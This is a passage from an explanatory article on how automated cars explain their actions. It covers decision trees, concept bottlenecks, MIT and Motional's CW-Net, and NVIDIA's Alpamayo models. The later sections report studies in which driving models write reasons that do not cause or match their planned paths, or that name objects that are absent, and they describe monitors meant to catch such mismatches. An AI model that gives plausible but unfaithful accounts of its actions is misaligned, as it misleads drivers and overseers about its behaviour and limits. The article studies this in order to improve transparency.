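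1. It collected the trees that had voted for the winning action and picked the one whose questions recurred most often among them.
2. It followed the current frame through that tree and merged repeated questions about the same feature.
3. It ranked the remaining conditions by how much each had contributed to the prediction, and dropped those well below the top one.
4. It looked up an English phrase for each condition that was left in a fixed list.

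One result was "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" is engineers' term for the car itself. The system could also produce a what-if explanation by finding the nearest branch of the tree that ended in a different action and reversing the answer at the point where the two paths split.

In the motorway scene, a similar tree with columns for lane lines and cones could produce "Lane markings are faint, so the car is slowing down" and "If the lane markings were clear, the car would keep its speed." The second sentence may be more useful for correcting a driver's mental model, because it implies that cones alone would not make the car slow down.

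The London system could not have produced either sentence, because Omeiza and colleagues left static objects out of the table. In one clip, the car had to change lanes because its lane ran into roadside buildings. The table had no column for buildings, so the system gave the car's plan to move right next as the reason for its move to the left.

Each explanation came with a measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the training examples at the end of the path:

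$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of those examples that belong to action *i*. If nine of ten were stops and one was a move, *S* is about 0.47, and if all ten were stops, *S* is 0. A car could stay silent when *S* is high. But the mistaken explanation about the buildings had an *S* of 0. *S* measures how consistent the examples were, so it cannot show that the table lacks the real cause.

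The forest predicted the right action 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for always guessing "move". The researchers split individual frames at random into training and test data, so nearly identical neighbouring frames may have ended up in both sets, which would inflate the score.

Twenty people with UK driving experience then rated the explanations for twelve four-second clips, three for each action. On average, 14 of the 20 judges rated the explanation fully correct for stops, but only 2.3 did for lane changes to the right. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that explanations were more intelligible and plausible for stopping and moving than for changing lanes, and attribute the weaker results partly to having few lane changes to learn from. The what-if explanations fit this pattern less well, because those for moving received the fewest "correct" ratings, an average of 6.7 compared with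 13 for stopping.

In an automated car, a forest like this would run alongside the driving software and learn to predict its actions, so the reason it produces may not be the reason the car acted.

### Concept bottlenecks

Engineers can tie the words more closely to the driving by making the control command depend on them. In a *concept bottleneck*, the software first scores the camera image against a list of written descriptions, called concepts, and then predicts the command from the scores:

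$$c_i = \frac{g(x)\cdot h(t_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(t_i)\rVert}, \qquad \hat{y} = f(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

Here *x* is the image and $t_i$ is the *i*-th of *k* descriptions. The function *g* turns the image into a list of numbers, and *h* turns each description into a list of the same length. The score $c_i$ is higher the more closely the lists for the image and $t_i$, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The function *f* turns the scores into a command $\hat{y}$, such as a steering angle.

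The next table shows an invented example with three descriptions. Here *f* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get a change in speed.

| Description | Weight | Score on fresh lines | Score beside the cones | Effect beside the cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded lane markings | −120 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −36 km/h |
| Road construction site | −60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −21 km/h |
| Clear motorway | +60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +6 km/h |

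Where the lane markings are fresh, the effects cancel out and the car keeps its speed. Beside the cones, they add up to −51 km/h, so the car slows from 130 to 79 km/h. The description with the highest score is "road construction site", but the faded markings have the largest effect. A car that announced the highest score would therefore give its driver the wrong main reason. An engineer can check this by setting the score for faded markings back to 0.10. The car then slows by only 27 km/h.

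In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built a model of this kind at the University of California, San Diego, with researchers from Toyota. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to list traffic scenes, first in general and then by topics such as weather and lane changes. They added human-written captions from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and removed duplicates by hand, which left 643 descriptions.

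Their *f* is a Longformer, a neural network for long sequences, and is much harder to inspect than a weighted sum. It processes the scores of many frames together. It also takes the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead as direct inputs, so the command does not depend on the descriptions alone. The researchers explained each scene using its highest-scoring descriptions, which carries the risk shown in the invented example.

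The model predicted the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The table gives its average errors on commuter drives around San Francisco, mostly on highways, along with those of opaque models that use image features people cannot interpret.

| Model | Steering error | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, 643 descriptions | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Concept bottleneck, 100 descriptions | 0.27 | 0.22 |
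| ResNet image features and Longformer | 0.03 | 3.79 |
| CLIP image features and Longformer | 0.03 | 7.95 |
| Vision transformer and Longformer | 0.06 | 5.23 |
| GapFormer, an earlier model | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The full bottleneck predicted distance better than most of the opaque models, but its steering error was 23 times that of the best one, probably because a phrase such as "a car in the lane ahead" gives some information about the gap but none about the lane's exact curve. Greer and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added scene summaries from CLIP and another image model to a path planner. The average error three seconds ahead rose by 42%, and ratings based on expert judgement fell in every type of scene they reported, including construction zones.

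Shorter lists of descriptions often did better. When Echterhoff and colleagues used a random 100 of the 643 descriptions, both errors fell. They suggest that many of the 643 were near duplicates or too fine to distinguish in small images. A random cut is risky for explanations, however, because any particular description, such as faded lane markings, has only a 16% chance of being kept. The best length is also uncertain. On the nuScenes recordings, the distance error was 0.02 with 48 descriptions, 0.51 with 100 and 4.01 with 300, which looks more like noise than a steady trend.

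The researchers also checked whether the descriptions were correct by showing crowdworkers short videos with three descriptions each. According to the individual answers, all three were correct in 23% of the nuScenes cases and 19% of the San Francisco cases, and none was correct in 9% and 15%, respectively. A car that read out one of the three at random would be wrong more than 40% of the time.

Echterhoff and colleagues propose using the Longformer's attention, the weight the network gives to each moment, to decide when to explain. In three selected recordings, attention rose sharply when a trailer appeared alongside and when the car reached a T-junction in the rain, and dropped when a lane change left the road ahead free. Sudden changes could signal that something worth explaining has happened, but no driver has tested the timing. The model needed 0.1 seconds per prediction on a workstation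 graphics card, but with data processing it handled only about one minute-long sequence per second. MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have since built a system that explains a car's decisions in real time, as Daws (2026) reports in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions*.

### Models that write their own reasons

A vision-language model takes in images and produces text, so it does not need a fixed list of phrases. Some of these models write a reason and plan the car's path in one process. The chipmaker NVIDIA develops a family of them called Alpamayo.

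NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the first of these works. The model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short text giving a driving decision and its causes. A second network then refines a random path step by step into a drivable one for the next six seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this network draws on the images and motion data as well as the text. The text is therefore one of several influences on the path, whereas in a strict concept bottleneck everything passes through the words.

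NVIDIA trained the model to write in this style with 700,000 labelled video segments. Labellers chose the decision from a closed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes. They could name any cause, and the suggested categories included lane lines, construction and visibility. The cause had to be visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the text would not refer to later events. Labellers also had to prefer the immediate cause to background conditions, such as a stopped car ahead rather than the red light beyond it. By that rule, the model should cite the worn line before the roadworks in the motorway scene, and might write "Slow down because the right lane line fades beside the cones." People checked roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

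After training on these examples, the model could still produce text that named causes absent from the scene or described one action while it planned another. NVIDIA then trained it further, rewarding text that another model graded as sound and text that matched the planned path. The grades improved by 45% and the match between text and path by 37%.

The text the model writes is mainly meant to improve its driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that planned only a path.

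Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, found that general vision-language models can detect cones and barriers at roadworks but tend to base their reasoning on more familiar things, such as traffic lights. They ran separate detection software on recordings of work zones and listed each object with its position and rough distance. A large language model then used the list to write training examples in the form "decision because key factors".

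When the labelling model had the list, its text gave the number and position of the objects. Without the list, it wrote generic phrases such as "a construction zone ahead", which may well be enough for a driver who has just looked up from an e-mail. Either version may omit the worn line, because object detectors detect what is present and may not list a line that has worn away.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a smaller model on these examples and tested it on 2,032 frames. When it planned only a path, 14.7% of the paths hit an obstacle. With written reasons the share fell to 12.3%, and it fell to 7.0% after the researchers also rewarded the model for steering in the direction it had stated. Before that reward, the stated direction and the path disagreed in about a fifth of cases, and afterwards they always agreed. The reward checked only the direction of steering, so full agreement does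 not mean that the cones mentioned in the sentence caused the car to steer that way. The paths were predictions drawn on recorded images, and no car drove them.

Reported delays vary widely. NVIDIA's test car took 99 milliseconds to produce an output with the first Alpamayo. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured about four seconds with the public version on a powerful desktop computer, in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. A car at 130 km/h travels about 144 metres in that time. The text alone took one to two seconds, because the computer produced about ten tokens (words or parts of words) a second and each reason had 11 to 20.

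If a car considers several paths, the public version of the model writes a separate reason for each. These reasons may differ, so a maker would have to choose which one the driver hears. Jeon and colleagues avoided this choice by modifying the model to write one reason for all six paths. Together with other improvements, this change cut the time from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds, and the paths were about as accurate as before.

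Newer versions are closer to practical use. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that runs on NVIDIA's in-car computer. According to an automatic summary of the post, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path. It writes a reason only when the driving calls for one, which saves computing time. This could also mean the car gives fewer explanations, but a scene that is routine for the model may still puzzle the driver.

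NVIDIA opened a larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* from TMTPost. Carmakers may adapt it and build it into their vehicles. The report presents the written reasons as a way for developers to check the model's decisions, not as messages to drivers. The messages that General Motors, Ford and Tesla list for their current cars are fixed phrases.

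Carmakers may also decide that they do not need a driving model that generates text. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a model with 68 million parameters that outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. A carmaker that chose such a small model would probably have to add a separate component to give reasons.

### Coverage, delay, wording and checking

| Method | What it can name | Delay before speech | Wording | How to check it |
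|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on limits | Limits that engineers anticipated | The waiting time, such as half a second | Fixed | Compare the logged value with the limit |
| Decision trees | Conditions in the training table | Probably negligible | Fixed phrases in a template | Follow the path through the tree |
| Concept bottleneck | Descriptions on the list | 0.1 s, or about 1 s with data processing | Fixed | Change a score and run the model again |
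| Reasoning model | Almost anything, including things that are not there | 0.1–0.2 s on car hardware, about 4 s on a desktop computer | New each time | Compare the text with the scene and the path |

On fast hardware, saying a reason aloud takes longer than generating it with any of these methods. A reason of 11 to 20 tokens is perhaps 8 to 15 words and takes three to six seconds to say. "Lane markings not visible" takes less than two. A reasoning model could also produce messages this short, but its makers would have to train it to.

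Varying the wording of a message can also change how certain it sounds or what it permits, as Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*. "Lane markings are hard to see" and "Lane markings not visible" may describe the same scene, but a driver could take the first as information and the second as a reason to grab the wheel. A maker can test a fixed phrase once, but a model that composes new sentences may produce one that has never been tested on drivers.

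Checking such text at scale requires another model. NVIDIA scores the reasons its driving models write with AlpaJudge, a model it calibrated against human judgements. Jiang and colleagues had one person with automated-driving experience grade 100 training examples, and GPT-5.2 agreed with that person on whether the example was good enough in 92 cases. Both checks concern how good a reason looks for the scene. Outsiders cannot examine what the first Alpamayo learned from because NVIDIA has released neither its 80,000 hours of driving data nor its training recipe, as KE:SAI notes.

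A carmaker could combine the methods. Jiang and colleagues restricted their labelling model to choosing each decision from 28 fixed options, and a carmaker could similarly restrict a car's model to a list of phrases already tested on drivers. The car would then recognise more kinds of scenes than hand-written rules cover, but it still could not explain anything missing from the list.

Makers could also use a rule for the trigger cue and a reasoning model for the later reason explanation, when a few seconds' delay hardly matters. But a plausible, invented cause in that explanation could do lasting harm by misleading drivers about the car's limits.

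## Is the reason the car gives the real one?

On a private test track, a self-driving car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver, who sat at the wheel ready to step in, assumed the car was stopping for the cone. Researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, explains that the planning software was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Tomov is an engineer at Motional, which ran the test with MIT.

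If the car had displayed "Braking for traffic cone", the driver would have believed it, because a cone stood there and cones are a good reason to brake. The message would have been plausible but not faithful, since the cone did not cause the stop.

| Message | Does it match the road? | Does it name the cause of the braking? |
|---|---|---|
| "Braking for traffic cone" | Yes | No |
| "Braking for stopped vehicle" | No | Yes |

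"Stopped vehicle" is a more useful explanation than "traffic cone", even though it is false about the road. A driver who reads it and sees an empty lane learns that the car sometimes brakes for nothing. Reading "traffic cone" would instead lead the driver to expect stops at cones, with no warning of the next stop on an empty road.

A basic test of whether an explanation is faithful is to remove the cause the car names, since the car should then act differently. The test is inconclusive when two causes are present and either alone would be enough. Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but not that the software ignored cones. To find out what did cause the stop, the researchers had to look inside the software.

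### How CW-Net ties the words to the path

The car was running CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, which MIT and Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. It is a form of concept bottleneck, fitted into a planner that already exists. It works in five steps:

1. The planner turns sensor data into a summary of the surroundings, a list of numbers that no person can read.
2. In the original planner, a final layer uses this summary to score the possible paths, and the car follows the best one.
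3. The researchers replaced that layer with a concept classifier, which turns the summary into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
4. A new scoring layer uses the concept scores to rate the paths.
5. A display shows the concept scores next to the planned path.

In simplified notation, *h* is the summary, *q* the concept classifier, and $s_k$ and $s'_k$ the scores that the old and new layers give to path *k*. The chosen path $k^*$ changes from

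$$k^* = \arg\max_k s_k(h) \quad \text{to} \quad k^* = \arg\max_k s'_k(q(h))$$

The summary now affects the path only through the concepts. If "approaching stopped vehicle" scores high when the lane is empty, that score can make the car brake, and the display shows the score. This is why Motional describes the explanations as "causally faithful".

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples and designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov reports that its driving differed by less than 1% from that of leading algorithms. But two planners can drive equally well overall and still choose different paths in a particular scene, so CW-Net's reasons explain the planner that contains it, not necessarily the original. If a maker kept the original planner in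 control and ran CW-Net alongside it, the reasons would no longer be guaranteed to explain the car's actions.

### The car that stopped for a cyclist

In another test, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver believed the planner was accounting for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen unsafe paths and that a backup braking system had overridden them.

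MIT News attributes the problem to a model that was not properly set up to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports more precisely that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but that nobody had configured the experimental planner to use that information.

CW-Net corrected the driver's belief here but did not give the reason for the stop. The low score showed only that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, and investigators had to find the backup system themselves. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but in this test the car braked because the backup system rejected the path that the concepts had produced. The claim of faithfulness therefore covers only the path the planner chooses, since other systems can still change what the car does.

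The same problem could arise in a car on sale, where emergency braking may act independently of the lane-keeping software. A message is faithful only if it comes from the system that acted. After an emergency stop, "Emergency braking: cyclist" would be faithful, but a reason from the planner might describe a path the car never took.

### Does the label fit the score?

An earlier version of the CW-Net paper reported that the classifier had a precision of 23% (the share of its detections that are correct) and a recall of 77% (the share of true cases that it finds). If these figures cover all concepts combined, then for every 100 moments when a concept applied, the classifier found 77 and also raised about 258 false alarms.

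An explanation can be faithful even when it reports a false alarm. The phantom vehicle was a false alarm, but it did cause the braking. A harder problem arises if the words on the display don't accurately describe the score behind them. For example, the score for "close to cyclist" might also rise near signposts, so that the car slows down for both. The explanation would be causally faithful in Motional's sense, because the score causes the braking. But a driver who reads "close to cyclist" on an empty street would think the car was detecting cyclists where there was nothing, when it was reacting to a signpost and would slow down at the next one.

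Fixed rules have the same weakness. Mud on the camera could lower the lane-line score and trigger the message "Lane markings not visible" even though the paint was clear, and the driver would blame the road.

### What people learned from the display

The earlier version of the paper also described an online study with 120 people. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour than those who didn't, with average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46. This is a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations, meaning the average person with explanations agreed less than about 94% of the people without them. But the display came close to giving participants the answer, so the result is strong evidence that people can read the labels and offers little evidence that they would drive more safely.

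According to The Rundown, the published research includes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people. The larger study compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, a harder test than comparing them with no information. The concepts improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including in surprising events. However, a person was driving the car in Motional's public-road recordings for this study. The planner's concepts therefore did not cause the movements on screen, so the result cannot support the claim that the explanations are faithful.

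In the track tests, an experienced safety driver sat at the wheel and watched for mistakes. An ordinary owner may not know how to interpret a low score for "close to cyclist". On their project page, the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios, and acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A driver has little time for that during a takeover, and the researchers did not measure takeover performance. CW-Net could be more useful to engineers, who can use its scores to decide what to test next, as the researchers did when they removed the cone.

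### What wrong explanations do to drivers

The fall in confidence among 232 people that *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* reports comes from an online experiment. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, describe it in full. Participants, whose average age was 23.6, watched videos of an automated car in scenes such as a construction zone at night or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person saw nine scenes three times, and only the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the three versions were:

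- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The car drove identically, lawfully and well each time. Ratings ran from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
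| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

A wrong reason alone lowered all ratings, and a wrong action lowered them further (all p < 0.001). Confidence in the driving fell by 1.48 points when only the reason was wrong. Announcing a wrong action that would have caused an accident lowered satisfaction and confidence by almost half a point more than announcing one that would not have.

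The design probably exaggerates these effects. Someone who watches the same scene three times with only the words changed will pay unusual attention to the words. The participants also had no controls, so their preference for taking over was about an imagined situation.

Kaufman and colleagues call the fall in confidence surprising because the driving never changed. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the explanation is faithful to what the driving software detected. If it is faithful and it calls a pedestrian a cyclist, the software has misidentified the pedestrian, and the driver has good reason to wonder how the car will treat the next one. If a separate program writes the explanation, the error may have nothing to do with the driving, and the driver loses confidence that the car deserves. Unfaithful explanations therefore do harm even when drivers notice the errors, because drivers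 cannot tell whether an error should lower their confidence in the driving.

Errors in explanations may be worse when drivers miss them. Kaufman's viewers could see that the supposed cyclist was a pedestrian. But Cabitza and colleagues, whose research Kaufman's paper describes, found that non-experts tended to overlook wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. A driver who looks up from an e-mail after a phantom stop may see only the cone and accept it as the reason.

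The effect of wrong explanations on takeovers is largely untested. Inaccurate information slowed takeovers in the robot experiment by Taylor and colleagues, but the errors were not about the car's reasons for its decisions.

### Written reasons that do not match the path

CW-Net has to plan through its concepts, but a driving model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo can plan a path without using the reason it has written. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, training can encourage this because going straight from images to a path is simpler than writing a reason and then planning from it.

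Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even when a human judge found the reasoning unchanged or worse, so better driving is not evidence of better reasoning.

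They also propose a way to score a written explanation. Let *o* be the camera view, $z_1$ the description of the scene, $z_2$ the justification, $z_3$ the decision and *a* the path. Each check *R* equals 1 if two of these agree and 0 if they do not:

$$F = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

*F* is zero if any of the five checks fails. A faithful explanation should pass all five, but an unfaithful one may pass them too. In the cone example, "There is a cone ahead" matches the camera view, the cone justifies braking, the decision is to brake, and the path slows the car. The explanation scores 1, although a phantom vehicle caused the stop.

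Foutter and colleagues trained a model to do well on checks of this kind. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than that of a model trained only to match its words to its actions, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare, artificially altered scenes. The improvement is useful, but the score measures consistency, so it cannot show that the words caused the path.

### How often do the sentence, the scene and the path agree?

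Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 sentences and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives. They checked by hand whether each sentence fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third failed, mostly because they described something that was not there. In one example, the model's stated reason for keeping its distance was a vehicle ahead in its own lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

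Of the 100 sentences that passed, 26 did not match the planned path, so only 74 of the original 150 pairs had both a sound reason and a path that carried it out. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rate may differ on ordinary roads. Sentences about following the vehicle ahead were sound in 40 of 52 cases, those that gave lanes or lane lines as a reason in 44 of 82, and those about changing lanes in 16 of 42. The result for lanes and lane lines is discouraging because lane lines matter most for the takeovers in this field.

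A mismatch was also a sign that the path might be unsafe. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001).

### Does the sentence influence the path?

The reason a car gives can match its planned path without having influenced it. Researchers have tested for influence by removing or changing the text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that models planned almost as well without written reasoning, but much worse without information about the car's motion and route. It concludes that the reasoning is probably a by-product, not a cause of the plan. However, the experiment compared models trained with different information, so it does not show whether a given model uses the sentence it has just written.

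*Lost in Fog* (2026), by contrast, found a link between the explanation and the path when it disturbed the sensor input of an earlier Alpamayo model in eight ways. When the written explanation changed, the path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. But a severe disturbance could change both the explanation and the path without either affecting the other, so this is only a correlation.

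Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same, rewrote the model's decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the shift that harmless rewording produced and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also counted how often a model that wrote "left" or "right" planned a path that ended on that side. The table gives the results for three models on the same set of real driving events.

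| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Average shift after rewriting the decision | Average shift with cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA usually went where its text indicated, probably because its text and path both follow the driving instruction it receives as input. Yet rewriting the text had only a tenth of the effect of blanking the cameras. On a second set of scenes, its path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases, and rewriting the decision again had little effect. Checking only for agreement would therefore wrongly suggest that AutoVLA's reasons were faithful.

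The Alpamayo models show the reverse pattern. Rewriting the text moved their paths further, but the stated direction predicted which way the path went no better than chance. Alpamayo-1.5 did no better than the earlier version, despite extra training meant to align its words with its actions.

Some of those mismatches may come from the shape of the road. Yu and colleagues point out that a curve can look like a lane change if the lane is ignored. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the end point of the path, so a car that nudged left while its road bent right would count as going right. This could partly explain why Yu and colleagues, who checked each path by hand, found a match in 74% of cases. Their sample also included many manoeuvres that involve no left or right movement, such as following another car.

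Road shape does not explain everything, though. When Manalu and colleagues digitally erased the object that a model's text had given as the reason, the new text no longer mentioned it, which shows that the text responds to the scene. The path did not always change with the text. When they erased a stopped truck, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed roughly the same.

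*VLADriveBench* (2026) tested models in a driving simulator. According to Yu and colleagues, it found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions, while ORION's only accompanied them. Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, and simulated images probably weaken its vision, so *VLADriveBench* treats the measured influence as an upper limit. That result is consistent with a modest influence, as is a test on real images, where rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about a fifth as much as blanking its cameras.

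These tests covered sentences about manoeuvres, such as turning or following another car. None covered takeover requests, where the model would have to explain why it cannot continue.

### Catching a mismatch before the driver hears it

A car could compare the sentence with the path while driving. Yu and colleagues built monitors in which a language model judges whether a path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Given only the path's coordinates, the monitors scored 0.56 to 0.62 on F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Adding the path's position relative to the lanes raised the scores to 0.65 to 0.82. False alarms were still common, and some unsafe paths matched their sentences.

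*Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that most other methods also encourage or measure agreement without guaranteeing it. Guarantees come mainly from rule-based software outside the driving model.

An imperfect monitor could still help decide which reasons the driver hears. If it flagged a mismatch, the car could leave out the reason and play only "Take over." The driver would miss one sentence if the flag was a false alarm, but could be misled if the monitor failed to catch a real mismatch.
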